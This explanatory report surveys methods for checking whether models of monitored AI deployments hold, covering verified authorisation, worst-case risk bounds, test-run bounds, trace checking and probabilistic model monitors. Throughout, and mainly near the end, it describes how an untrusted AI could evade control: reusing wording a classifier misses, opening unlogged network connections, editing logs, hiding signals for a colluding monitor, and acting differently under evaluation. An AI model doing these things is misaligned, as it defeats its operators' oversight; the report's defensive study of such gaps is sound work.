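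One way to narrow the gap is to run the verified code itself. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that authorises live tool calls with the same functions whose properties the developers proved in the proof assistant Lean. The trusted base still includes the Python code that carries calls to and from Lean, the behaviour of the tools, and the judgement of human reviewers. The monitor checks that an approval exists and that nobody uses it twice, but not whether the reviewer was right to give it. In the small game, the human's diligence likewise becomes an assumption once the engineer deletes the option to allow a flagged harmful proposal.

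### Bounding the risk when errors may be related

All of these proofs assume that a check gives a definite answer, but many real checks are classifiers with an error rate. In the small game, if a classifier catches each attack with probability 0.95 and its errors are independent, the chance of getting through twenty attacks unharmed is 36 percent. If the errors may be related in any way, the chance could be anything from 0 percent, if the classifier always misses exactly one attack, to 95 percent, if it misses either all twenty or none.

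Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate the worst case over all such relationships. In their example, an agent redacts sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B, and tries to send the combined file to an outsider. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B is sensitive with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if file B is sensitive.

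If the three events are independent, the problem with file A has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is not. The first condition raises 0.09 to 0.1, and the second means the two risks add up to 0.3. An operator who blocks actions with a risk of 30 percent or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under independence.

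The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that it never understates the worst case. On command-line tasks, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit, for limits of 20, 50 and 80 percent, and took about a fifth of a second on average. A simulation that assumed independence caught between 60 and 70 percent of these actions. Much of that shortfall arose because the simulation drew each probability from a range, rather than because it assumed independence. When the researchers used the top of each range instead, it caught between 83 and 96 percent.

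These figures show how closely the method approximates the exact worst case on small examples, but not how many real leaks it would stop. The researchers generated the error rates at random and left out the larger tasks. On long runs, the bound can rise to 100 percent even if each risk is tiny, and the monitor would then block everything. The method also needs a description of what each tool does to sensitive data, which is impractical for an agent that writes its own scripts.

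For untrusted AI, a more important assumption is that an attacker can't cause the classifier's errors. Solko-Breslin and colleagues make this assumption, though they allow errors to be related to each other. They suggest that it holds if the classifier's inputs come only from trusted sources or if the classifier is robust to manipulation, but they leave the question open. In a monitored deployment, the AI writes the proposals that the classifier reads. It can look for wording that the classifier misses and use it every time, so the error rate that the operators measured beforehand may no longer apply.

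## How much can clean test runs say about whether a game model is right?

An engineer can check a game model by running the real system many times and comparing each step with what the model predicts. Even after thousands of runs without a mismatch, the model may still be incomplete, because the runs test it only in the situations that came up, and an untrusted AI may look for others.

Board games suit the study of this problem because researchers know the true rules and can measure how much a mistake in the model hurts a player who relies on it. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write game models as Python programs. The language model reads a description of the rules and recordings of a few games between players who move at random. It then writes code for which moves are legal, what each move leads to, and when the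 game ends. The code must pass an acceptance test by correctly predicting every step in the recorded games, and the language model revises it until it passes or a fixed budget runs out. A planner, an ordinary search program, then uses the code to look ahead and choose its moves.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asked whether a program that passes is good enough to plan with. The paper is a single-author preprint on small games. Aguilar Martín constructed the most important cases to show that a failure can happen, so they don't show how often it happens.

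### A rule that random players rarely reach

In early work on small games with complete rules, every program that passed its tests was also right, or very nearly right, about the positions the planner visited. Aguilar Martín checked one tic-tac-toe program on all 5,478 positions that can occur and found no error that could affect play. A planner loses nothing by using a program that matches the true game exactly. In an experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 both with such a program and with the true environment.

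A failure requires a rule that seldom matters when players move at random but often matters when they play well. Such rules are hard to find. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules in Connect Four, and none met both conditions, because random players often reached by chance whatever a planner could force.

A chess-like game on a five-by-five board worked better. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the extra rule gives the win to the player with more pieces, whereas the original game would be a draw. Random players usually finish earlier, so the rule decided only 76 of 3,000 random games (2.5 percent). Skilled players keep their generals alive longer, and their games reached the limit 28 percent of the time in one measurement and 43 percent in another.

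A program without this rule predicts every step correctly in any sample where the rule never decides a game, so it can pass the acceptance test with 100 percent accuracy. To measure how much the omission weakens play, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was correct except for the missing rule. A planner using it then played against a planner with the full rules and the same computing budget. It won 0.404 of its games, counting a draw as half a win, compared with 0.495 when both planners had the full rules. Each condition had 2,400 games, and the 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. The difference of 0.091 is the *play cost* of the omission.

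The hand-written program isolates the effect of one rule, but it doesn't show that a language model would write such a program. A second experiment tested whether GPT-5.4-mini would, giving it 20 attempts with the incomplete rules and 20 with the complete ones.

| Program | Author | Passed the acceptance test | Win rate | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | human | if the rule decides no sampled game | 0.404 | 0.495 |
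| Rule missing from the instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | 9 of 20 | 0.345 | 0.499 |
| Complete rules in the instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | 20 of 20 | 0.471 | 0.495 |

In all nine attempts that passed with incomplete rules, the rule had decided none of the sampled games. In ten of the other attempts, it had decided at least one sampled game, and none of those ten passed. So the test works when the sample contains the relevant event. The nine programs that passed lost more often than the hand-written one, probably because they contained other mistakes.

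Testing on more relevant positions would not have helped much if the engineer had looked only at average accuracy. Even on the positions that the planner visited, programs without the rule were right at least 98 percent of the time, but the few positions they got wrong were the ones that decided games. A game model of a deployment can fail in the same way, since an AI action missing from the model may affect only a tiny share of steps and still cause harm.

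### How expected harm depends on the number of runs

Suppose a model lacks one rule, and the rule comes into play in a random run with probability r, which Aguilar Martín calls its rarity. Suppose also that the test exposes the omission as soon as this happens once. A single run misses it with probability 1 − r, so N independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. If they do, the model passes, and whoever relies on it pays the play cost. This gives

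expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)ᴺ.

For the chess-like game, with a play cost of 0.091 and a rarity of 0.025, the formula gives these values:

| Random runs | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.776 | 0.071 |
| 40 | 0.363 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 200 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

The expected harm of 0.007 is an average calculated before anyone runs the test. With 100 runs, the test exposes the omission about 92 times out of 100. In the other eight cases, the harm to the player is the full 0.091. If operators have seen 100 clean runs and the model does lack the rule, the figure that applies to them is 0.091 rather than 0.007.

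If the rule comes up half as often, about twice as many runs are needed. Reducing the expected harm in this game below 0.001 takes 179 runs. If the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, it would take about 45,000 runs.

Only fresh runs count towards N. An engineer who revises a model five times against the same 40 recordings still has 40 runs. The test setup also can't produce some of the events a model omits, so the chance of missing them is 1 however large N is. For example, tests on a machine without a network connection can't show what an AI would do with one. McCann's 70,000 test inputs had the same limitation for effects that bypass the directives.

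The factor (1 − r)ᴺ is exact for independent runs, but the play cost was measured for one game and one planner. Aguilar Martín proves that, in general, the play cost can't exceed the probability that the planner queries the model at least once about something the model gets wrong. If two copies of the planner, one with the true model and one with the faulty model, play using the same random numbers, they make the same moves until one makes a query for which the models' outputs differ. If that never happens, the games end identically, and if it does, the results can differ by at most one win.

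This limit can be reassuring when a planner rarely considers the faulty region, but not when operators relied on a model checker, because the checker examines every state and so uses the faulty part of the model every time.

### Why more examples did not repair the model

After a test finds a mismatch, someone still has to work out the missing rule. Aguilar Martín gave language models examples of the rule being applied and asked them to correct their programs. With 54 examples from real games and twelve rounds of revision, accuracy stopped improving at 0.959, and the programs still lacked the rule. When the instructions stated the rule, the model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

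The test software could have been part of the problem, since it cut error messages short and left out the correct results. Aguilar Martín fixed this and reran the experiment, but all twelve programs still lacked the rule. Most of them were right about everything else. The main experiments used GPT-5.4 models, and a few runs used two other model families, so a more capable model may well succeed.

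If a rule never came up in the sample, a better language model can't help, because the correct game model and the one missing the rule match on every recorded step. Choosing between them requires prior knowledge or a better specification. A language model asked to write a game model from a system's documentation is likely to repeat the documentation's omissions, even when the logs contain evidence of what is missing.

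### A bound when nobody knows what is missing

The harm formula requires r, which is how often whatever the model lacks would come up. Operators who don't know what the model lacks can't know r, but they can work backwards from the test and calculate how large the errors could be, given that it found none.

Let μ be the probability that a random run reaches at least one situation that the model gets wrong. If μ is greater than some value ε, then N runs all avoid these situations with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is less than e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

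μ ≤ ln(1/δ)/N, with confidence 1 − δ.

For 2,000 clean runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.0/2,000, or about 0.15 percent. A model that went wrong in a larger share of random runs than that would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the game, so it is useful for systems too large to enumerate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. After 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent.

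This form of the bound holds only if an engineer fixes the model before collecting the runs. If the runs also helped to build the model, it may fit them and fail elsewhere. Aguilar Martín gives a version for this case that allows for every program the language model could have written. For a program of 10,000 bits, this version gives no information until there are about 7,000 clean runs, and the bound reaches 0.0015 only after more than four million. Setting aside fresh runs for the final test requires far fewer runs.

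The test must also detect any error that a run reaches, which depends on what the test compares. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 write two programs for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. The instructions for the first mentioned the hidden square, while those for the second said only that players had a limited view. Both programs predicted the result of every move correctly, but the second was right about what a player could see in only 2 percent of cases. The acceptance test did not check what players could see, so more runs would not have exposed the error.

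In the game between the AI, the monitor and the human, this corresponds to a wrong information partition. An engineer could record thousands of proposals, flags and blocks, and find that each led to the expected state, without learning that the monitor can't distinguish certain harmful proposals from benign ones. Finding this out requires a separate test of which proposals the monitor can distinguish.

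Even when these conditions hold, the bound applies only to the distribution of runs that the engineer sampled. In Kaur's extreme example, all the harm lies in a region that test runs almost never enter but deployment runs almost always do, so clean tests give no upper bound on harm in deployment. Any conclusion about deployment needs a further assumption that connects the test distribution to the deployment distribution.

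For random and strategic play, such a connection exists but may be too weak to use. Suppose a game has at most d decisions, each with at most b options. A random player takes each option with probability at least 1/b, so a strategic player can be up to bᵈ times as likely to reach a given situation. In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with b = 3 and d = 8, this factor is 6,561. Multiplying the bound from 8,000 clean random games, 0.00037, by 6,561 gives more than 1, so the games provide no guarantee about strategic players.

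### Beacon: 8,156 correct answers and no wins

Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon in which this difference decides the outcome. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, one of two moves is safe and the other loses immediately. For a player of type t who has already made k safe moves, the safe move is the remainder when k + t is divided by 2. Players know their own type, so a competent player always survives. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type, and a player who guesses right wins if the opponent guesses wrong. A single safe move reveals the type of the player who made it, so anyone who has paid attention to the opponent's moves can easily guess right.

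Two random players both survive all eight turns with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536, while two competent players reach the final round every time.

The faulty program in this experiment has the correct rules but a wrong *belief function*, which computes what a player can infer about hidden facts. The function returns the opposite of the opponent's true type in the final round and is correct everywhere else. The author wrote both the game and the faulty function by hand. The test compared 8,156 of the function's answers with the truth across 2,000 random games and found no mismatch. A planner using the function lost all 1,200 of its games against a planner with correct beliefs. Two planners with correct beliefs always draw, so the fault lowers the planner's average score by exactly 0.5 per game.

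These results are consistent with the bound, which applies only to random games. The error comes up in 0.0015 percent of them, about a hundred times less often than the 0.15 percent that the bound allows after 2,000 clean runs. The planner, however, met the error in every game it played. The probability that 2,000 random games miss the error is 0.97, so the harm formula gives an expected harm of 0.485, almost the full harm.

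Aguilar Martín then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent reference player that used the true rules and beliefs. That game reached the final round, and the test found four mismatches among 8,190 answers and rejected the program. If the faulty program had generated the test game, its mistakes might have prevented play from reaching the positions that revealed them.

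One reference game was enough because every competent play-through of Beacon passes through the faulty region. If only one in fifty did, a single clean reference game would have been very weak evidence that the model was right.

A systematic search that always followed the longest surviving line of play also found the error, and it needed only 17 positions. This worked because every unsafe move in Beacon ends the game, which leaves one line to follow. In most games the number of lines grows exponentially, and a search that stops early without finding an error proves nothing about the lines it didn't reach.

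### Where the runs of an adversarial evaluation should come from

The operators of a monitored AI are in much the same position as the planner with the missing rule. They chose their safeguards by reasoning about a model, while the AI acts in the real system. If a bypass requires one particular sequence of six tool calls, with ten possible calls at each step, random runs will find it on average once in a million attempts, but an AI that knows the sequence can use it every time.

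Replaying real use is an improvement on random inputs, but its purpose is different. It is used to predict how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. The rates of misbehaviour they found correlated strongly with the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation software and the deployment software, and less from a change in what users asked.

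This method samples what ordinary users do, so like any sample it tends to miss rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90 percent. They add that a new model may have abilities that old conversations never prompt it to use, and a larger sample of the same conversations would not reveal them.

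An adversarial evaluation should therefore include many runs in which a capable AI knows the safeguards and tries to defeat them. If a share λ of the N runs comes from such an attacker, the bound for that attacker is ln(1/δ)/(λN). If the attacker accounts for half of 2,000 runs, the bound is 0.003. The random half is still useful because it may reach situations the attacker never tries.

The resulting bound covers only the attacker in the test. A different AI may attack differently, and its runs would then follow a different distribution. Even the same AI's test runs may not represent its behavior in deployment, since models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, as Williams and colleagues note.

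Testers also cannot plan with the true rules, as the reference player in Beacon did. If anyone could write down the true rules of a deployment, the operators would put them in the model. The test AI has to discover a move that the model omits by trying things in the real system, and the testers then need a way to recognise that move, for example by checking the logged events against the model. A clean result may mean only that the test AI was not a good enough attacker.

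Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred attempts by an expert or an AI as one trial if each attempt is based on what was learned from the last. The attempts aren't independent, and a second trial has to start from the beginning with nothing carried over. Twenty such campaigns contain 2,000 attempts, but N is 20, so the bound is 15 percent rather than the 0.15 percent that 2,000 independent attempts would give. The 15 percent bound describes how often a whole campaign might succeed, which is the more relevant quantity if the deployed AI can learn from its failures.

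A campaign can nonetheless provide far more evidence than a single random run if it usually succeeds when there is something to find. Kaur gives an invented example in which a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. It therefore fails against 10 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of acceptable systems, a failure would divide the odds by only 1.5.

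To use this reasoning, operators have to measure how often their testers succeed against a system with a known flaw. For a game model, they could build a copy of the deployment that contains a bypass, have testers look for it, and repeat this with different testers and bypasses. Real omissions are probably harder to find than planted ones, because operators can plant only the kinds of bypass they have thought of, so the success rate would still be an optimistic estimate.

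## How can records of real runs be checked against the model?

Even if a test AI finds a move that the game model omits, the testers can overlook it among thousands of logged events. *Trace checking* finds such moves automatically by checking whether the model has a run that matches the *trace*, the recorded sequence of events in one real run. Much of the published work uses models written in TLA+, a language that describes a system by its variables and the steps that may change them.

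### A log from the small game

Suppose a deployment with an AI, a monitor and a human logs proposals, decisions and network connections. An engineer maps each kind of log entry to a step in the game. A program then reads the log line by line and keeps a list of the states the game could be in.

| Line | Logged event | Matching step in the game | Possible states afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | the run begins | – | start |
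| 1 | the AI submits proposal 17 | propose benign or propose harmful | benign proposal, harmful proposal |
| 2 | the monitor passes 17 | pass | work done, harm |
| 3 | the AI submits proposal 18 | return to start, then propose | benign proposal, harmful proposal |
| 4 | the monitor flags 18 | flag | flagged benign, flagged harmful |
| 5 | the human blocks 18 | block | start |
| 6 | the AI's machine opens a network connection | none | none |

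Line 1 leaves two possible states because the log doesn't record whether the proposal was harmful. Line 3 matches two steps, an unlogged return to the start followed by a new proposal. The game has no way out of the harm state, so the program drops that possibility at this point. Line 6 records a network connection, but the game is back at the start, where the AI can only make a proposal. No step matches, so the list of possible states is empty and the program rejects the trace.

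A rejection can come from a wrong model, faulty logging, or a wrong mapping from the log to the model (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024, *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*). The connection in line 6 might come from a routine software update, in which case the engineer should correct the mapping. If the AI opened it, the game lacks a move, so the engineer adds the move and runs the model checker again. If the connection can do harm directly, it is a case of "act directly", and the operators' guarantee no longer holds.

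The treatment of line 3 shows how an accepted trace can mislead. In the game, nothing happens after harm, so the program concludes that proposal 17 was benign once proposal 18 arrives. In a real deployment, proposal 17 could have copied a password without interrupting the work. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) warn of this problem with incomplete logs in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*. The checker fills in the missing values, and it may accept a faulty run by choosing values that differ from the real ones. In their extreme case, the log records only the number of steps, so any run of the model with that length matches it.

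### Refuting a model and confirming it

A model covers a deployment only if it includes every run the deployment could produce. If a real run falls outside the model, and the engineer has ruled out errors in the log and the mapping, then the model doesn't cover the deployment. Coverage can't be confirmed by any finite number of runs that fall inside the model. For example, the first five lines of the log fit both the small game and a game in which the AI can also open network connections. A large random sample can bound how often runs would fall outside the model, but it can't show that no such runs are possible.

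An accepted trace also doesn't show that the real system can take every step in the model. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Specula* that trace checking tests whether the code's actions can occur in the model, but not whether the model also allows illegal actions. This is dangerous when the model gives the operators moves they don't really have. Suppose the human's "block" button sends a message to a queue that no program reads any more. Every trace fits the model as long as no reviewer presses the button.

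Operators should therefore deliberately use each of their own moves in a logged run and log the effect of each one. Line 5 records that the human blocked proposal 18, but only an entry from the program that executes proposals could show that the proposal didn't run.

### How a model checker compares the two

Cirstea and colleagues state the problem with two sets. S contains every finite run that the model allows. T contains every run that agrees with the log, with arbitrary values for whatever the log leaves out. The trace is compatible with the model if

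S ∩ T ≠ ∅.

The stricter condition T ⊆ S would reject almost every incomplete log, since T includes runs with absurd values for the missing variables.

To search for a common run, the engineer writes a second TLA+ specification that reuses the model's steps but allows each one only if it matches the current line of the log. The model checker TLC then explores this restricted model. If TLC reaches the last line of the log, the trace is compatible with the model. If it can't, no single run accounts for the failure, but the longest partial match shows where the log stops matching the model.

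TLC has to search more when the log records less. One of Cirstea and colleagues' examples is two-phase commit, a protocol in which a coordinator completes a transaction only after every participant has reported being ready. For a run with 16 participants and 90 log entries, TLC explored 91 states when the log recorded all variables and events. When the log recorded only event names, TLC explored about 557,000 states in a search that stopped at the first match, and a search for all matches didn't finish within an hour.

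Even from the sparse log, which recorded only event names, TLC found one serious bug in less than a minute. The bug arises if the coordinator counts "ready" messages without recording who sent them. When a participant resends its message after a delay, the coordinator counts it twice and completes the transaction too early.

Cirstea and colleagues found discrepancies in every system they tried, and many were harmless. One program, which detects when a distributed computation has finished, allowed a machine to send a message to itself, which the specification ruled out. In other cases, the code did in one step what the specification did in two. An engineer who starts checking the logs of an AI deployment should expect many such discrepancies at first. Each one has to be investigated, because until then a harmless discrepancy looks the same as one caused by a bypass.

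### Six bugs in a Microsoft protocol

The best-documented case is the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a platform on which Microsoft runs a tamper-proof ledger service. Its servers use a modified version of the Raft protocol to agree on one list of transactions. Once enough servers hold an entry, it is *committed*, and no server may discard it. Howard and colleagues wrote a TLA+ model of the protocol with 17 kinds of step and compared it with traces from their test software.

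Adding 15 log statements and adapting the test software took about a day. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. The engineers spent that time extending TLC, working out whether each mismatch came from the code or the model, and finding ways to relate the two when their steps differed. Lost messages, for example, left no entry in the log, so the engineers let the model lose messages before any logged step. A second model, which describes what clients of the service can observe, took about one engineer-week because the engineers already had the tools and experience.

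The project as a whole found six serious bugs before they affected users:

| Bug | How the engineers found it |
|---|---|
| A server could win an election without a majority in every active group of servers | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
| A leader could commit entries from an earlier leader's term too soon | comparing code and model by hand; simulation later exposed a faulty first fix |
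| A leader could commit entries after receiving a rejection | trace checking exposed a mismatch, then simulation of the corrected model found the violation |
| A server could discard committed entries | investigating test runs that failed trace checking |
| A server could confirm more entries than it had received | trace checking during work on the previous bug |
| A departing server could stop responding too early and leave the network stuck | simulation, after the engineers made the tests and the model more realistic |

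The third bug shows how the methods work together. In the model, a leader's record of what another server holds stayed the same after a rejection, while in the code it could decrease. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code. Simulation, which explores random runs of the model, then found a run of 34 states that broke one of the main safety properties. The engineers turned this run into a test, and the real code failed it. Model checking could not have found the bug earlier, because the model described a protocol that the code didn't follow.

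The fourth bug had been occurring in existing tests, which passed because their assertions were too weak to detect it. An adversarial evaluation can miss problems in the same way if testers count only the attacks that reach a predefined target. Checking the full log against the model can reveal an unexpected step in a run that the testers scored as safe.

Other projects report similar finds. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a tool whose traces revealed mistakes in the TLA+ models of the storage engine WiredTiger. The tool also found a bug in the concurrent data structure BAT that BAT's developers had missed and then confirmed. These reports come from the people who built the tools, and they don't show how many discrepancies the tools missed.

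CCF's logging is switched off in the version customers use, so the traces come from tests. For an AI that may behave differently in deployment, operators would want to check live logs as well. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes a step towards this for Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Its method divides the stream of audit events into batches and saves checkpoints between them.

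### AI systems that repair the model

Specula uses AI coding agents to automate the whole process. The agents write a TLA+ model of a program, insert log statements, collect traces, and revise the model until the traces fit. Cheng and colleagues applied it to 48 open-source systems and report 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68. Full runs took 1.4 to 9.9 hours, while earlier models of comparable systems took the researchers months.

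The agents tend to make a model fit a trace by allowing too much behavior. In a system called Kudu, one trace showed a server replacing the end of its log. The agent changed the model so that a server does this whenever a message arrives, although it should do so only when the entries conflict. The revised model fit the trace, but it also allowed a delayed message to delete committed entries. Specula caught the error by checking the revised model and finding that it violated a safety property.

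That safeguard would need care in a deployment of untrusted AI, where the property is "no harm" and nobody yet knows whether it holds. An agent that has to produce a model satisfying this property could do so by deleting the AI move that leads to harm. Cheng and colleagues expect trace checking to reject a model that is too restrictive, but it can catch this deletion only if one of the traces contains the deleted move. Operators should therefore require evidence from the real system before anyone removes an AI move from the model, especially if an AI proposes the removal.

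### Testing with inputs and outputs

A log contains whatever happened to occur. In *model-based testing*, the tester chooses the inputs and uses the model to decide which outputs are acceptable. A widely used standard for this is *ioco*, short for input-output conformance. An implementation i conforms to a specification s if, for every trace σ of s,

out(i after σ) ⊆ out(s after σ),

where "out" is the set of outputs that can come next. In the words of *A conformance relation and complete test suites for I/O systems* (2019), the implementation "cannot emit a symbol" that the specification doesn't already offer as an output at that point. Silence, which the theory calls *quiescence*, counts as an output too.

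In the small game, testers can treat the AI as the implementation and the operators' decisions as its inputs. After line 5, the only output the game allows is a new proposal, so the network connection violates ioco. Testers can also treat the monitor as the implementation and send it proposals, which it must pass or flag under the game's rules. If the monitor crashes and never answers, its silence also violates ioco, whereas a trace check would accept a log that stops after line 3.

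These tests resemble a game in which a tester picks inputs and a system picks outputs. This suggests a link to alternating simulation, the relation that carries a guarantee from an abstract game to a detailed one. *Tester versus Bug* (2018) showed that ioco corresponds to alternating trace containment, which is weaker than alternating simulation and compares enforceable runs. That result covers *deterministic* models, in which the trace so far determines the current state.

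Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans (2019), in *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement*, studied models without this restriction. They disproved an earlier conjecture that ioco and alternating trace containment coincide for these models too. They also showed that a variant of ioco called *uioco* coincides with a slightly weaker form of alternating trace containment, provided that the models represent silence explicitly and the specification can be in only finitely many states after any trace.

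Ioco and uioco differ in how they treat inputs that the specification may leave undefined. Suppose that after one press of a button, the specification could be in either of two states, and only one of them defines what a second press does. Ioco requires the implementation to follow that definition, while uioco lets it do anything after the second press, because the specification might be in the other state. The researchers recommend uioco.

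They also conclude that no realistic test from outside can establish alternating simulation. Janssen and colleagues give the example of two vending machines. In the first, pressing the button leads to a state from which the machine may serve coffee or tea. In the second, pressing the button settles which drink comes out. A customer can't tell them apart, because both machines sometimes serve coffee and sometimes tea. But only the first machine has a state with both options, so alternating simulation fails in one direction.

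An engineer who wants to connect a game model to a running system by testing therefore has to settle for a relation between traces. This loses nothing for deterministic models, because ioco, uioco, alternating trace containment and alternating simulation all coincide there, as Janssen and colleagues note. The small game isn't deterministic if the log records only that a proposal arrived, because the resulting state also depends on whether the proposal was harmful. Adding this fact to the log, for example from a later audit, makes the game deterministic.

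Each of these relations is a claim about every trace, so testing can refute it but not establish it. The relations also assume that the implementation and the specification have the same list of inputs and outputs, so a network connection can count as a forbidden output only if the tester decided in advance to watch for network connections.

### Betting against a probabilistic model

A trace check finds only events that the model rules out, so it can miss large errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose a classifier flags 95 percent of harmful proposals in the model but only 70 percent in the real deployment. Every flag and every miss in the log is still possible in the model, so the trace check finds no error. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that detect such errors while a system runs. We call such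 a program a *model monitor* to distinguish it from the monitor that reviews the AI's proposals.

Nobody knows the real probabilities exactly, so an *interval model* gives a lower and an upper bound for the probability of each next state. The real system is consistent with the model if its probabilities stay within these bounds after every history. The probabilities may change from step to step and may depend on anything that happened earlier.

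The model monitor tests the model by betting against it. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes all of it at every step. Each bet assigns a payoff e(x) to every possible next state x, and the monitor multiplies its wealth by the payoff of the state that occurs. A bet is *fair* if its expected payoff is at most 1 under every probability distribution the model allows. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20.

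If the model is right, the expected wealth never exceeds 1, however long the run lasts. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the expected wealth is at least 20 times the probability of getting there, so that probability is at most 1/20. Jean Ville proved the general form of this inequality in 1939. The bound covers the entire run, so operators can check the wealth after every step without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5 percent.

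### The windy line

Kurečka and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves left or right along a row of cells. In the model, it reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85 and otherwise slips the other way. In reality, a wind that the model omits blows to the right, so a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.95 and a move to the left with probability 0.55.

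Suppose the agent always tries to go right. The model monitor bets at a payoff of 1.1 if the agent moves right and 0.4 if it slips left. The bet is most favourable to the gambler at the upper end of the interval, where its expected payoff is

0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995.

This is below 1, so the bet is fair. Because the payoffs multiply, the logarithm of the wealth grows by a sum, and its average growth per step in the real wind is

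0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045.

The wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches ln 20 ≈ 3.0, which takes about 3.0/0.045 ≈ 67 steps. If the success rate were 0.85, which is consistent with the model, the logarithm would fall by about 0.056 per step and the wealth would shrink towards zero.

A more aggressive bet can do worse even though its expected payoff is higher. A bet that pays 1/0.85 for moving right and 0 for slipping is also fair under the model, and in the real wind its expected payoff is about 1.12, compared with 1.065 for the first bet. Its wealth reaches 20 only if the first 19 moves all succeed, which has a probability of about 38 percent. If a slip happens before then, the wealth drops to 0 and stays there, so the test never raises an alarm.

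In practice, the gambler doesn't know the wind's direction and has to learn it from the run. How fast it learns depends on what it tracks. Kurečka and colleagues compared three designs on a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chooses left nine times out of ten. A gambler that knew the wind in advance would need about 130 steps.

| What the model monitor uses to place its bets | Average steps to an alarm |
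|---|---|
| separate estimates for every cell and move | about 2,100 |
| only how probable the model considered each outcome | about 1,200 |
| the predicted probabilities and the positions of the cells | about 350 |

The first design has to detect the wind separately in each cell, while the second pools evidence across cells but doesn't distinguish left moves from right moves. If the agent chooses each direction half the time, the second design never detects the wind, because moves succeed at an average rate of (0.95 + 0.55)/2 = 0.75. That is the middle of the model's interval, although both individual rates lie outside it. A classifier's weakness could go undetected in the same way if it did better than expected on one kind of harmful proposal and worse on another. Its average would look right until the AI began to favour the second kind.

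Kurečka and colleagues' own design, used in the last row, places many different bets in parallel and averages the resulting wealth. The average still satisfies the bound on false alarms. They prove that, as α becomes small, this design raises an alarm about as quickly as the best single betting rule of its type.

### Results on 925 cases

The experiments cover 925 cases in 23 simulated environments, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps in each case. The false alarm rate stayed below 5 percent in each of the 148 cases where the environment was consistent with the model.

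The researchers counted missed errors only among the 210,221 runs from altered cases in which an idealised gambler who knew the true probabilities raised an alarm. The new design missed 5.0 percent of these runs, compared with 15.8 percent for the design based on predicted probabilities and 21.5 percent for the one with separate estimates. In the grid environments, giving the new design access to positions nearly doubled the number of runs in which it raised an alarm.

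The environments are standard benchmarks and simple grids, and the researchers introduced the errors themselves. None of the systems tested was trying to avoid an alarm. The results are good evidence that the method controls false alarms and that the choice of information matters, but they are little help in predicting how quickly it would detect an error in a model of an AI deployment.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a model monitor that always bets at a payoff of 1 satisfies it without ever raising an alarm. As with trace checking, an alarm is evidence against the model, and the better the search was, the more informative the absence of an alarm is. The model monitor also agrees with trace checking on impossible events, because it raises an alarm at once if an outcome occurs that has probability zero throughout the model.

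### What an AI can keep out of the record

Both methods depend on a complete and accurate log. If the AI's machine has a network route that no program records, the small game's log ends after line 5 and fits the model perfectly. An AI that can edit the log can also make it fit the model, so the entries should come from components that the AI can't influence. A model monitor for the classifier can compare the flag rate for harmful proposals with the model only if somebody finds out which proposals were harmful, including those that the classifier passed.

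An AI can also keep its visible behaviour within the model. The guarantee would still hold if the log recorded everything that mattered and the operators followed the strategy from the proof, because the proof covers every run of the model. But an AI can exploit details that the mapping discards. If it hides a signal in a proposal and a colluding monitor passes it, the log contains "proposal" and "pass", just as it would if both were honest.

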